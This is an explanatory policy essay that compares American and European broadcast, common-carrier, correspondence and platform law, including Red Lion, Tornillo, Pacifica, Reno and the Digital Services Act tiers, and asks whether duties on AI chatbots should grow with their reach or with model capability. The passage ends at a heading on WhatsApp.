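# Broadcast Regulation and Private Correspondence Law as Templates for AI Rules

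## What are the two legal models, and where does an AI chatbot sit between them?

Communications law in most democracies treats a message to the public differently from a message to one person. Radio and television stations need a licence and answer to a regulator for what they air. Letters and telephone calls are private, and the state needs legal authority, usually a warrant, to open a letter or tap a call. AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which answer questions in ordinary language, have features of both broadcasting and private correspondence, and lawmakers writing rules for them can borrow from either body of law.

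A chatbot's advice reaches each user privately, like a friend's, but it comes from a single source, like a television station's coverage. When someone with a bad cough asks a chatbot whether last winter's leftover antibiotics will help, nobody else sees the exchange, and it feels about as private as a note to a doctor. But the same model answers millions of other people that day, many of them with coughs, and if it tends to recommend the pills, it has that tendency with everyone. Scale also matters when people ask which candidate to vote for. A friend who gives slanted advice over the phone might move one vote, while a television station with slanted coverage might move thousands, and broadcasting law has a long record of rules about balance.

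### Three traditions and a warning

The usual way of classifying these legal models comes from the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who published *Technologies of Freedom* in 1983. In a passage that Brookings' *Technologies of Freedom, Revisited* reprints, Pool described a "trifurcated system" in which American law had, over two centuries, built separate rules for print, common carriers and broadcasters.

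Print publishers are free to publish without a licence or prior review by officials. Common carriers must carry everyone's messages on equal terms and do not choose their content, which is how the mails, the telegraph and the telephone worked. Broadcasting means sending the same content to the general public, historically by radio or television under licence. The government controlled broadcasting most tightly. Officials could revoke a station's licence if they found that it had breached the "fairness doctrine", which required balanced coverage of controversial issues.

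Pool thought the American constitution allowed only two models, one for print and one for carriers. According to Nadel (1984), in *Electrifying the First Amendment*, Pool argued that every medium starts under the print rule, and that if economic conditions produce a monopoly, the government may impose only the kind of rules it applies to carriers. A chart in Pool's book compares a company's monopoly status with its right to control content, and Pool read the courts as refusing to let any company have both. A cable company with a monopoly would therefore have to open its wires to others. In this view, broadcast regulation was a mistake made in the 1920s and 1930s, when applying the First Amendment to radio seemed impractical. The country could perhaps tolerate the mistake as long as it also had a free press and open telephone lines.

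Pool observed that a single cable could carry calls, television and the text of a newspaper, and that a newspaper could travel by cable, telephone line or radio wave. He called this the "convergence of modes". The law set its rules by medium, but the medium no longer indicated what kind of communication it carried. Pool feared that the strictest rules would spread and leave future communications "unnecessarily regulated under the unfree tradition of law". In that case, printers who became electronic publishers would lose freedoms that printers had won over five hundred years.

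Nadel's example of a service that fit more than one legal model is teletext, which put pages of text on a television screen. Wire-service reporters and print editors wrote it, so it resembled a newspaper. It was also a broadcast because it went out over the airwaves, and where it came over a telephone line, the carrier rules seemed to fit too. In 1983 the US Federal Communications Commission declined to apply the fairness doctrine to it. A chatbot is similarly hard to classify, although teletext sent every household the same pages.

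Pool was right that the categories would break down. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) describes how digital technology did this in the 1990s. Calls began to travel over cable television networks and video over telephone wires, and software rather than the network determined what the service was. There is much less support for Pool's prediction that broadcast regulation would spread to the press. Robinson (1984), in *Book Review*, promptly objected that press freedom had grown stronger during the decades in which television came to dominate. The Supreme Court had widened protection for reporting on public affairs in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, and companies had owned both newspapers and broadcast stations for fifty years without broadcast rules being applied to the newspapers.

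Robinson conceded that mixing functions confuses regulators, and gave the example of a "smart" terminal from the telephone company AT&T. The terminal was part telephone equipment, which was regulated, and part computer, which was not. The regulator at first treated it as telephone equipment, but by Robinson's account a 1982 settlement between AT&T and the government ended the broader dispute in favour of deregulation. In that case, convergence moved the regulated product toward looser regulation. The history therefore supports a weaker claim than Pool's, which is that when a new service fits two categories, someone has to choose between them and could choose either one.

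Nadel disagreed with Pool on a different point that matters more for AI, which is who holds First Amendment rights. Pool tended to give them to whoever ran the medium. Nadel proposed that the amendment protects the people who compose and receive messages, and protects the owners of the equipment only so far as they act on those people's behalf. This distinction separates a telephone company from a newspaper quite clearly, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot's provider, the company that makes the model or service available to users, because the provider runs the equipment and its model also composes the reply.

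### The secrecy of letters and calls

Pool's three traditions concern who may control what a medium carries, but chatbots require a fourth that concerns who may inspect it. Private correspondence means messages between people who choose their recipients, and the law protects it against interception and inspection. In *Ex parte Jackson* (1878), the United States Supreme Court held that officials need a warrant to open a sealed letter in the mail, just as they would to search papers in someone's home. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), it extended the constitutional protection to a telephone conversation. The European Convention on Human Rights requires public authorities to respect correspondence, along with home and family life.

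This tradition overlaps with common carriage. A telephone company has heavy duties toward the public, and it also must not listen to calls except where running the network requires it. Because these duties apply to the company and secrecy protects the conversation, a legislature could, at least in principle, combine broadcast-style obligations with correspondence-style secrecy. It could impose duties on a business because of its size and still keep every message private.

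This is hard to carry over to chatbots because a telephone company is never one of the two parties talking, while a chatbot provider's computers are at the other end of the chat. They have to process the question to answer it. The provider also often keeps a record, and how far the law protects that record is in dispute.

The table compares a chatbot's answer with four older kinds of message. It is based mostly on American law and simplifies a good deal.

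| | Who speaks | Who chooses the recipients | Who may inspect | Who is liable for the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | The writer | The writer | The postal service, the outside only; the police with a warrant | The writer |
| Telephone call | Both parties | The caller | The police with a court order; the carrier within narrow limits | The person who said it |
| Broadcast | The station and the people it puts on air | Nobody: anyone with a receiver can tune in | Everyone, including the regulator | The station as well as the speaker, with some exceptions |
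| Social media post | The user | The user in part; the platform's ranking decides who actually sees it | The platform and whoever can see the post | The user; American law largely shields the platform, while EU law can hold it liable if it knows of illegal content and leaves it up |
| Chatbot answer | Disputed: the model produces the words, the provider trained or deployed it, the user prompted it | The user, who is normally the only recipient | The provider, within its own terms and privacy law; courts and police through legal process | Unsettled |

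A chatbot is like a letter in who receives its words, but more like a broadcaster in who speaks, because one company's system produces every answer. On a social network, users write the posts and the company has a large say in who reads them, whereas with a chatbot the company's system writes the answers and the user decides who reads them. Platform rules are mostly based on the assumption that the company is handling other people's speech, which is hard to apply to chatbots.

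### Reach and capability

Proposals for AI rules often use two measurements, reach and capability. Reach is the number of people who directly use a service or model in a given period. Capability is what a model can do, whether or not anyone outside its developer uses it. Because capability is hard to write into a statute, laws often use training compute instead, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Either measurement can set a threshold above which extra legal duties apply.

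The biggest chatbots now reach audiences on the scale of the biggest social networks. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Roughly one in twelve of them pays. In September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026) also offered outside developers an audience of 1.2 billion, without saying what period the count covered. Google's Gemini app had 950 million monthly users on 22 July 2026 and more than a billion by 11 August, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026), though Google did not say how many more. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports growth of 350 million users over twelve months.

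These numbers are not directly comparable. Someone who opens an app only once in a month counts toward the monthly total but toward only one of that month's weekly totals, so ChatGPT's lead is bigger than 1.2 to 1. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares that with the eight and a half years Facebook took, but Facebook's 2012 announcement of a billion users counted monthly visitors, so the comparison if anything understates how much faster ChatGPT grew. All of these counts come from the companies themselves, which matters once a legal duty depends on them.

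It is also hard to decide which users to count, because an app's users are only some of the people a model serves. Brookings notes that Gemini also runs inside Gmail, Google Docs and Samsung devices, and that Microsoft's products have ChatGPT built in. Other companies' software also sends requests to Google's models, and by late October that traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (a token is a word or a piece of one), up 40% in three months by Rijo's figures. A traveller who talks to an airline's assistant may be using Gemini without having opened the Gemini app. A law could therefore produce very different results for the same company depending on whether it counts the app's users or the model's.

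Reach and capability often rise together, since a good model attracts users, but a weaker model can have far more users than a stronger one. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a model from its GPT-3.5 series, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August, scored around the top tenth on the same exam, but in December its only users were OpenAI's staff, its testers and a handful of partners.

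A rule with a threshold of, say, 50 million users would have covered only the weaker of the two models that winter. By most outside estimates, the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would have covered only the stronger one.

### The question and the answers on offer

Should obligations on AI systems grow with the number of people a system reaches, with what the model can do, or with both?

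People who favour regulating chatbots by their reach argue that a wrong answer about antibiotics for a cough is a small private misfortune in one conversation but a public health problem in a million, and that the company responsible should have to look for it. The EU's Digital Services Act already takes this approach to platforms and search engines, with extra duties for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

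People who favour rules based on capability are concerned about other harms. A model that can break into a hospital's computers or explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous in the hands of a single user, and perhaps before anyone outside the laboratory uses it. On this view, the number of users is the wrong measure of danger, and rules that depend on it take effect too late. Combined schemes attach some duties to the model according to what it can do, such as testing before release, and others to the service according to its audience, such as checking how it handles questions about elections.

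Other answers reject the choice. One treats a chat as correspondence, which the law should mainly protect from outsiders, however many other people are having similar chats. Another, suggested by Pool's principles, would presume the freedom of print and require any provider that becomes a monopoly to serve everyone on equal terms.

Brookings comes close to that last position by way of competition policy. It argues that rules about what models do matter but miss the essential problem, a few firms' power over the chips, cloud computing, models and routes to customers that everyone else needs. It says regulators should first require access to these on fair and non-discriminatory terms, subject to security and safety, then turn to audits, civil rights and consumer protection. Dominance would trigger these rules, and neither a user count nor a compute figure measures it directly. A company could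 dominate the supply of models to other businesses while having hardly any users of its own.

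## Why has the law been stricter with broadcasters and carriers than with newspapers?

Two American decisions suggest that the law does not get stricter as an audience gets bigger, despite a common belief that it does. That belief fits television, which reaches more people than a pamphlet and needs a licence, and it would make a chatbot with a billion users an easy case for strict rules. But in 1969 the Supreme Court held that a radio station in Red Lion, a small town in Pennsylvania, had to give free airtime to a man whom one of its programmes had attacked. Five years later it held that the *Miami Herald*, Florida's largest newspaper, did not have to print a reply from a candidate whom its editorials had attacked.

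American judges mostly gave reasons other than audience and influence for regulating broadcasters, and those reasons changed from one technology to the next. European lawmakers talk about both much more openly.

### Scarce frequencies

In the early 1920s American radio stations transmitted on more or less any frequency they liked and interfered with each other. Congress responded in 1927 by creating the Federal Radio Commission, which gave frequencies to applicants who would serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced it in 1934. A licence was a privilege that most applicants could not have, so the government could ask for something in return.

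John R. Brinkley, a doctor in Milford, Kansas, came up against that bargain early. He controlled a hospital and a radio station, KFKB, where he spent three half-hours a day on a programme called the "medical question box". Listeners wrote in with their symptoms under code names. Brinkley diagnosed them on air and usually recommended numbered remedies sold by druggists in his own association. On 1 April 1930 he prescribed for 44 patients and recommended his own preparations to 34 of them. The association supplied nearly three-quarters of the station's income that spring.

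The commission refused to renew the licence, partly because it thought that prescribing for unseen patients based on a letter endangered public health. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal in *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio Commission* (1931). The judges reasoned that because frequencies were limited, the commission had to consider the quality of the service, and that broadcasting could not be a mere adjunct of one business. A dissenting commissioner argued that answering individual listeners was point-to-point communication, which did not belong on a broadcast frequency at all, but he would have let the station continue on probation if the prescribing stopped.

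Brinkley's medical advice on KFKB is probably the closest precedent for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because each answer was for one person and all of them came from one source. A readers' poll in *Radio Digest* ranked KFKB the most popular station in the country around that time, but the D.C. Circuit did not mention the size of its audience. The commission's power over Brinkley came from the broadcast licence, and a chatbot does not need one.

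### The fairness doctrine

The best-known condition on broadcasters was the fairness doctrine, which the FCC set out in its mature form in 1949. It required a station to give public issues adequate coverage that accurately reflected opposing views. The station had to present the other side at its own expense if no sponsor would pay, and had to find suitable material if nobody offered any. It had to balance its coverage as a whole, not every programme, and had a good deal of freedom in choosing how.

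The FCC added more specific rules in 1967. When a programme on a controversial issue attacked someone's honesty or character, the station had a week to notify that person, send a script, tape or summary, and offer time to respond. A station that endorsed a candidate had 24 hours to contact the rivals. These rules were separate from the "equal time" law for candidates. Congress wrote that law into the 1927 statute, and it still exists.

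The test case began in November 1964 with a 15-minute broadcast by the Reverend Billy James Hargis on station WGCB. Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a book criticizing the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. He claimed that Cook had lost a newspaper job for making false charges and had worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked the station for free time to reply. It refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time.

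In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the FCC, mainly because broadcast frequencies were scarce. If a hundred people want to broadcast and there are only ten frequencies, ninety must stay silent, and the ten who receive licences have no better constitutional claim than the others. The Court concluded that the government may therefore require a licence holder to act as a kind of trustee and air views that would otherwise have no outlet. It put the rights of viewers and listeners ahead of the broadcaster's.

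The opinion uses "reach" to mean how far a signal travels, which has little to do with audiences. The Court observed that the human voice carries so short a distance that half the country could talk while the other half listened. Radio signals travel much further, so they interfere with one another, and that problem would have been just as bad if nobody had tuned in.

Supporters of the doctrine had also argued that, even without scarcity, Congress could limit "the power of those who sit astride the channels of communication". People now make a similar argument about large AI providers. The Court said in a footnote at the end that it did not need to decide the point.

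By the time of *Red Lion*, scarcity was a weaker argument than it had been in 1927. According to the FCC figures in the case, stations had taken or applied for all 40 commercial channels on the older VHF television band in the ten largest markets, and 44 of the 45 on the newer UHF band. Across the hundred largest markets, though, 84 of the 297 UHF channels were still free. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that existing stations owed their advantage over newcomers, including their audience's habits, to the government's original choice of licensees. In 1978, the Court upheld limits on newspaper owners holding broadcast licences in the same community. The limits were meant to promote diversity in the mass media, but the Court again relied on the scarcity of spectrum to explain why they were constitutional.

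The broadcasters had also warned in 1969 that stations would avoid controversy altogether if every controversial programme obliged them to air replies. The Court called this "at best speculative" and added that if it proved true, "there will be time enough to reconsider the constitutional implications".

In a 1985 report, the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine made stations more timid, and that the growth of radio, broadcast television and cable had given the public plenty of other sources. It kept enforcing the doctrine because it was unsure whether Congress had written it into law. In 1986 the D.C. Circuit held that Congress had not. Congress then passed a bill to do so, but President Reagan vetoed it in June 1987. That August the FCC abolished the doctrine in a case about a Syracuse television station that had run advertisements for a nuclear power plant. The D.C. Circuit upheld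 the decision in 1989. The personal attack and political editorial rules lasted until 2000.

Political talk radio spread quickly after the FCC dropped the fairness doctrine in 1987, which fits the agency's claim that the doctrine had discouraged opinion. But music was moving to FM at the same time and AM stations needed other programming, so the end of the doctrine may not be the only cause. The Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*, so the doctrine's constitutional basis formally remains, though only for broadcasters.

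### The newspaper with no duty to reply

Pat Tornillo, who led a teachers' association in Miami, ran for the Florida legislature in 1972. The *Miami Herald* published two scornful editorials about him and refused to print his replies. A 1913 Florida law entitled a candidate attacked by a newspaper to a free reply, in as conspicuous a place and in the same kind of type as the attack, and made it a crime for the newspaper to refuse.

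In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court spent several pages on the argument for the law, which was mostly about size and influence. In 1791, when the First Amendment took effect, starting a newspaper was cheap and readers had many to choose from. By the 1970s, chains and news agencies dominated the business, and a background paper for a press-reform task force found effective competition in only 4 percent of large cities. In many places, the owner of the only newspaper also owned a television and a radio station. Supporters of the law concluded that a few companies could now shape public opinion, and that only the government could make them answerable for it.

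The justices did not dispute these facts, but they unanimously struck the law down, "[h]owever much validity" the argument might have. They held that ordering a newspaper to print something is as much a command as ordering it not to. Printing a reply takes space and money, so editors "might well conclude that the safe course is to avoid controversy". Requiring a reply would be unconstitutional even if it cost the newspaper nothing, because choosing what goes into a newspaper is the editor's job. The Court wrote that a responsible press was desirable but that the Constitution did not require one.

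In 1974 the Court accepted the prediction about timid editors that it had called speculative in 1969, without mentioning *Red Lion*. Justice Byron White, who had written the *Red Lion* opinion, wrote separately in *Tornillo*. He agreed that a newspaper is not a public utility and thought the government should stay out of newsrooms, even though he observed that the press was "steadily becoming more powerful".

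The licence is the obvious way to reconcile the two cases, since the government had denied WGCB's frequency to others but nobody had kept the *Herald*'s rivals from owning a printing press. This difference is probably not enough, because in most cities getting into publishing was about as hard as getting into broadcasting. In 1976 Lee Bollinger, a First Amendment scholar, argued instead that the two media were not very different in principle, but that a country could sensibly regulate one and leave the other free. Rules for broadcasters would widen the range of views on air, and a free press would expose the regulators if they abused their power. His defence depends less on which medium is regulated than on some important medium being left free, so it is harder to sustain if one technology starts to absorb all the others.

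### Intrusion, children and bottlenecks

*FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978) gave a different reason for broadcast rules. On an October afternoon in 1973, a New York station played "Filthy Words", a 12-minute routine by comedian George Carlin about words that nobody could say on the air. A man who heard it in his car with his young son complained. The FCC declared that it could have punished the station, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed, 5–4.

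The justices gave two reasons. First, broadcasts enter the home, where people have a right to be left alone, and a warning at the start does not protect listeners because they are always tuning in and out. Second, broadcasts are accessible to children, including those too young to read, and a broadcaster cannot turn children away as a bookshop can, because it cannot check who is listening. The FCC's list of four considerations added unconsenting adults and scarce spectrum but did not include audience size.

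The Court's argument was about a single listener at home, who hears something offensive before there is time to switch it off. The Court did introduce that argument by describing broadcasting as having "a uniquely pervasive presence in the lives of all Americans", which sounds like a point about reach. The justices also stressed that their decision was narrow and did not cover, for example, a two-way radio conversation between a cab driver and a dispatcher.

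In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend this reasoning to the telephone. Companies were selling recorded sexual messages that people could hear by dialling a number, and Congress had banned both the indecent and the obscene ones. The Court struck down the ban on indecent messages. As *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997) later recounted, the Court distinguished these calls from radio because callers had to take deliberate steps to hear the messages, and "[p]lacing a telephone call" is not like being surprised by a broadcast.

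*Sable* deserves more attention than it usually gets in arguments about AI. One company supplied one recording to a great many people, each alone on a private line, and services in New York alone had been receiving several million calls a month. The justices focused on what each caller had chosen to do, not on whether the number of listeners turned a private call into a broadcast. Unlike a recording, a chatbot responds to its user, who chooses the question but not the answer. Even so, someone who opens an app and types is much more like the callers in *Sable* than like the father in the car.

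Cable television raised the question of control over the route into the home. In 1992 Congress passed the "must-carry" rule, which required cable companies to set aside some of their channels for local broadcast stations. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend the looser *Red Lion* standard to cable, because cable had no shortage of spectrum and no interference. The Court also refused to treat cable companies like newspapers. According to the official summary, reprinted in the University of Oregon's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC*, the physical connection between the television set and the cable network gave the operator "bottleneck, or gatekeeper, control" over most programming that entered the home.

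Even the only newspaper in town cannot stop its readers from getting a magazine, but a cable operator could keep a rival channel out of the house altogether. In the key passage, quoted by the magazine AJR, the Supreme Court majority said the government may act against private control of "a critical pathway of communication". The majority was referring to physical control, though, and the University of Oregon's text adds that merely asserting that a market has failed does not exempt a regulation from the ordinary First Amendment standards.

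The must-carry rules survived partly because they distinguished between programmers by how their signals travelled, not by the content of their programmes. The Court therefore applied "intermediate scrutiny", under which the government must show an important interest and must not burden speech much more than necessary. In 1994 it sent the case back for more evidence that local stations were in danger. In 1997 a majority of five justices upheld the rules, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*.

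In *Reno* (1997), the Supreme Court considered a law that made it a crime to send or display indecent material online where minors could see it. The government defended the law by citing *Pacifica*. The justices reviewed the reasons they had accepted for regulating broadcasting, which were a long history of government regulation, scarce frequencies and an invasive medium, and found that none applied to the internet. Users seldom came across sexual material by accident, and anyone with a telephone line could publish. The Court held the indecency provisions unconstitutional.

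*Reno* is the only case in this series that cites a large and growing number of users, and there the number was an argument for freedom. When explaining that the internet was not a scarce resource, the Court mentioned the government's estimate that 40 million people used it and that 200 million would by 1999. More users meant more speakers, and any of them could become "a town crier" heard much further away than someone shouting on a street corner.

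That reasoning applies less clearly to chatbots. Each new internet user was a possible author, whereas new ChatGPT users write their own questions but get their answers from OpenAI's models. They can also use those answers to write and publish more than they could before. A court could reasonably see ChatGPT's growth as growth in speech or as growth in one company's influence, and *Reno* settles only the first kind of case.

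### Europe counts the audience more openly

European judges have been more willing to allow regulation of broadcasting because of its power. In *Jersild v. Denmark* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights said that audiovisual media often have a more immediate and powerful effect than print. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the court voted nine to eight to uphold Britain's ban on political advertising on television and radio. Animal Defenders had argued that the ban made no sense when it could advertise freely online. The majority replied that people choose what to look at on the internet, so information there did not have the same simultaneous impact as broadcasts.

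Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in separating influence from scarcity. In 1981 it ruled that legislators would have to protect diversity of opinion in broadcasting even if frequencies were no longer scarce and stations no longer expensive. Its later rulings refer to broadcasting's wide effect, topicality and power of suggestion. In the United States, by contrast, the end of scarcity became a reason to repeal the fairness doctrine.

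The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which sets minimum rules for television and video services, contains the same idea. It covers services under a provider's editorial responsibility whose principal purpose is to provide programmes to inform, entertain or educate the general public. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, describe these as mass media, meaning services that a significant proportion of the public could receive and that could have a "clear impact" on it. They exclude private correspondence, such as emails to a limited number of recipients, and electronic versions of newspapers and magazines.

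The directive defines a programme as moving images, with or without sound, so it does not cover an ordinary text chatbot, however many people use it. An AI service that produced video for the public might come closer, but someone would have to show that a clip made at one user's request is a programme for the general public, and that the provider has editorial responsibility for it.

The directive does not set a single number for "mass", but it adjusts some duties to the audience. On-demand services have lighter rules than scheduled television because, according to the recitals, viewers have more control over them and they have less impact on society. Since a 2018 amendment, European works have had to make up at least 30% of on-demand catalogues, but providers with a low audience or low turnover are exempt. The European Commission's guidelines define a low audience as a share of less than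 1% in the country concerned.

In Germany, whether a broadcaster needs a licence depends partly on audience size. Under the older broadcasting treaty between the federal states, a gamer who streamed live on a regular schedule could need the same kind of licence as a television channel. In 2017 regulators told PietSmietTV, a channel on the streaming site Twitch, that it needed one. The Interstate Media Treaty, which replaced the older treaty in November 2020, exempted programmes that average fewer than 20,000 simultaneous users over six months. It also exempted programmes of only minor importance in forming individual and public opinion, whatever their audience size.

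The 20,000 limit counts the average number of people watching at the same time, whereas AI companies publish monthly totals. A streamer with an average of 15,000 simultaneous viewers may reach several hundred thousand different people in a month and still not need a licence. The limit also applies only to broadcasting, which the treaty defines as a service for simultaneous reception, with editorial content that follows a schedule. A chatbot has no schedule or common programme, so the limit does not apply to it even if tens of millions of people are online at once.

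German law also uses audience size to regulate the largest broadcasters. If a company's television channels reach an average annual share of 30% of viewing, the treaty presumes that the company has dominant power over opinion, and regulators can refuse it further channels. This is about as direct a link between reach and legal duty as broadcasting law offers, but it does not extend to print. *Bild*, the country's best-selling newspaper, needs no licence at any circulation, although German press laws give people a right to reply to its factual statements, a right the *Miami Herald* did not have to grant.

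### What a common carrier owes

Common carriers also have heavy duties, but of a different kind and for a different reason. These duties come from English common law on ferrymen, innkeepers and people who carried goods for hire. A traveller at a river crossing had little choice of ferry, and a merchant could not watch goods after handing them over, so judges required anyone in these trades to serve all customers on reasonable terms. American law later applied the same principle to railways, the telegraph and the telephone.

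For a telephone company under the Communications Act of 1934, the arrangement works like this:

1. The company offers its service to the public at large and must connect anyone who makes a reasonable request.
2. It must charge reasonable prices and may not discriminate unreasonably between customers. It cannot charge a newspaper more because it dislikes the editorials.
3. It transmits what the customer sends, to where the customer directs it, without changing the content.
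4. Because it neither chooses nor alters the message, it is usually not liable for what the message contains.

In *Anderson v. New York Telephone* (1974), a man had put defamatory recordings about a clergyman on equipment he rented from the telephone company and invited the public to call and listen. New York's highest court held that the company had not published the recordings, even though anyone could dial in to hear them, because it had only supplied the line.

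These duties follow from the kind of business and its customers' dependence on it, not from the size of its audience. A rural telephone cooperative with a few hundred lines was a common carrier just as AT&T was.

Carriers' duties also require neutrality, which is the opposite of controlling content. The fairness doctrine required a station to think about what it aired, whereas a carrier must not let its opinion of a message affect whether the message arrives. American law tends to remove liability for content when it removes control over it, even for broadcasters. Stations may not censor candidates who use equal time, so, as *Red Lion* notes, they are immune from defamation claims over what the candidates say.

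Requiring carriers to be neutral conflicts in practice with letting them filter. In 2018 the FCC decided that text messaging was not a carrier service, and one of its main reasons was that mobile companies needed to be free to block spam. A carrier rule for chatbots would run into the same problem, because providers refuse to explain how to make nerve agents and most people want them to refuse. A rule that every customer may open an account on equal terms would be workable, but requiring the model to produce whatever the customer asks for would forbid the safeguards that other AI laws require.

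It has also been hard to decide who is a carrier under American law. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes a telecommunications service, which transmits the user's information unchanged, from an information service, which offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving" and otherwise using information. Only the first is subject to carrier duties. The FCC put broadband internet access in the first category in 2015, moved it to the second in 2017 and moved it back in 2024. Both times it chose the carrier category, it also adopted net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic or taking payment to favour some of it.

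On 2 January 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's 2024 net neutrality rules. The Supreme Court had ruled the previous summer that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the statute itself. It concluded that broadband companies are information services because they give customers the capability to retrieve information, and that the FCC's carrier rules therefore can't apply to them. The court's reasoning did not depend on the number of subscribers. Some states, including California, still have their own net neutrality laws.

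If broadband access is an information service because it helps people retrieve information, a chatbot is more clearly one, since "generating" information comes first in the statute's list of what such services do. Imposing federal carrier duties on chatbots would therefore probably require a new act of Congress. Jamison (2026), in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, reports that the volume's contributors disagree about much else but all think technology quickly overtook the categories in the last such act. For AI, Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when the 1996 act passed, wants a new expert commission, while Jamison expects that such a body would write rules that keep a fast-moving industry from changing.

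### Which reasons could apply to a chatbot?

The old grounds for regulation fit chatbots very unevenly:

- Scarcity of frequencies does not apply. A new chatbot takes no channel away from anyone, and people can download capable models and run them themselves. Advanced chips and electricity are in short supply, but that is economic scarcity, which the Supreme Court declined to consider in *Red Lion*.
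- Intrusion applies only at the edges. The user normally opens the app and asks. An assistant that speaks up unprompted from a phone, a car or a toy is closer to the radio in *Pacifica*.
- Protection of children could apply, especially to voice assistants that a child can use before learning to read. But a provider can try to check a user's age, as a bookshop can and a radio station cannot. That supports duties toward minors and makes it harder to justify restrictions on everyone, which is also how *Sable* and *Reno* came out.
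- Bottleneck power depends on the product. Someone who dislikes one chatbot can usually open another in a minute. The argument is stronger where a phone or an office system allows only one assistant, or where an assistant decides which news sites and shops its user gets to see. Must-carry and common carriage suggest a remedy of equal access for rivals, and give no support for policing the answers.
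- Influence on opinion is the reason that fits best, and the only one of the five that clearly grows with the number of users. It is also the one on which the two legal systems differ most. German and European judges accept it for broadcasting, though their statutes define broadcasting in ways that leave chatbots out. The U.S. Supreme Court heard it at length in *Tornillo*, conceded that there might be something in it, and ruled for the newspaper.

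## How do platform laws make duties grow with the number of users?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, goes further than European broadcasting rules by placing extra duties on any platform with enough users, whatever people use it for. The top tier includes social networks, clothes shops, app stores, pornography sites and Wikipedia.

### The tiers of the Digital Services Act

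The Act regulates intermediary services, which carry or store information that other people supply. A service in any tier must also meet the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Examples | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Every intermediary | Internet access companies, domain name registries, private messaging | A public contact point, clear terms of use, a response to official orders, reports on content moderation |
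| Hosting services | Web hosting, cloud storage | A way for anyone to report illegal content, reasons for each removal, a report to the police of suspected threats to life |
| Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public | Social networks, marketplaces | A complaints system, labels on advertising, an explanation of how recommendations work, no manipulative design, protection of minors |
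| Very large platforms and search engines | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Risk assessment, mitigation, independent audit, data for researchers, a supervisory fee |

Firms with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover are exempt from most of the platform duties, unless they reach 45 million users.

Each year, a company in the top tier must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, which the Act groups under illegal content; fundamental rights; elections and public debate; and health and the protection of minors. It must also do this before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must then reduce the risks it found, for instance by changing the design of the service or the way it ranks posts, and pay an independent auditor to check the work. The EU's General Court listed the other duties in *Amazon EU Sàrl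 v European Commission* (2025). The company must offer a version of each recommendation system that does not profile the user, publish information about the advertisements it shows, give researchers access to some of its data, and set up an internal compliance department.

These duties require a company to look for the harm its own system does and explain what it is doing about it, whereas the American fairness doctrine required a station to air opposing views. The DSA leaves it to other laws to define which content is illegal or harmful.

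The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for the top tier. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% (Peers, 2026). National regulators can also fine smaller services up to 6%, so growth changes a company's duties and its supervisor but not the maximum percentage. By 6 November 2026, the Commission's list of designated services recorded three fines: €120 million for the social network X, €200 million for the shopping platform Temu and €550 million for its competitor AliExpress. The Commission fined X partly under a rule against deceptive design that binds all platforms, and partly under two rules on advertising archives and data for researchers that bind only the largest.

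The figure of 45 million is a tenth of the EU's population. In *The application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), the European Commission traces it to the lawmakers' view that a service poses risks of a different scope once it reaches "a significant share" of the population. Lawmakers did not base the threshold on any measurement of harm. The Commission must adjust it if the population moves at least 5% from its 2020 level, but the population has so far grown by only 2.7 million. Because the threshold is a share of the whole EU's population, a social network used by everyone in Portugal, and only there, would have fewer than 11 million users and stay out of the top tier.

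In practice, duties under the Act grow in one large step, at 45 million EU users. Above that threshold, the formal list of duties stays the same. Roblox, a games platform with 46.6 million EU users, has the same list as YouTube, which has 416.6 million. Under the Act, mitigation should be proportionate, so YouTube may have to do more under each item, but only the supervisory fee rises directly with each additional user.

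Companies can reach the top tier quickly. Temu opened in the EU in April 2023 and was in the top tier by the end of May 2024. Companies can also leave it. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornography site, in May 2025 because the site had fallen below the user threshold.

### WhatsApp on both sides of the line

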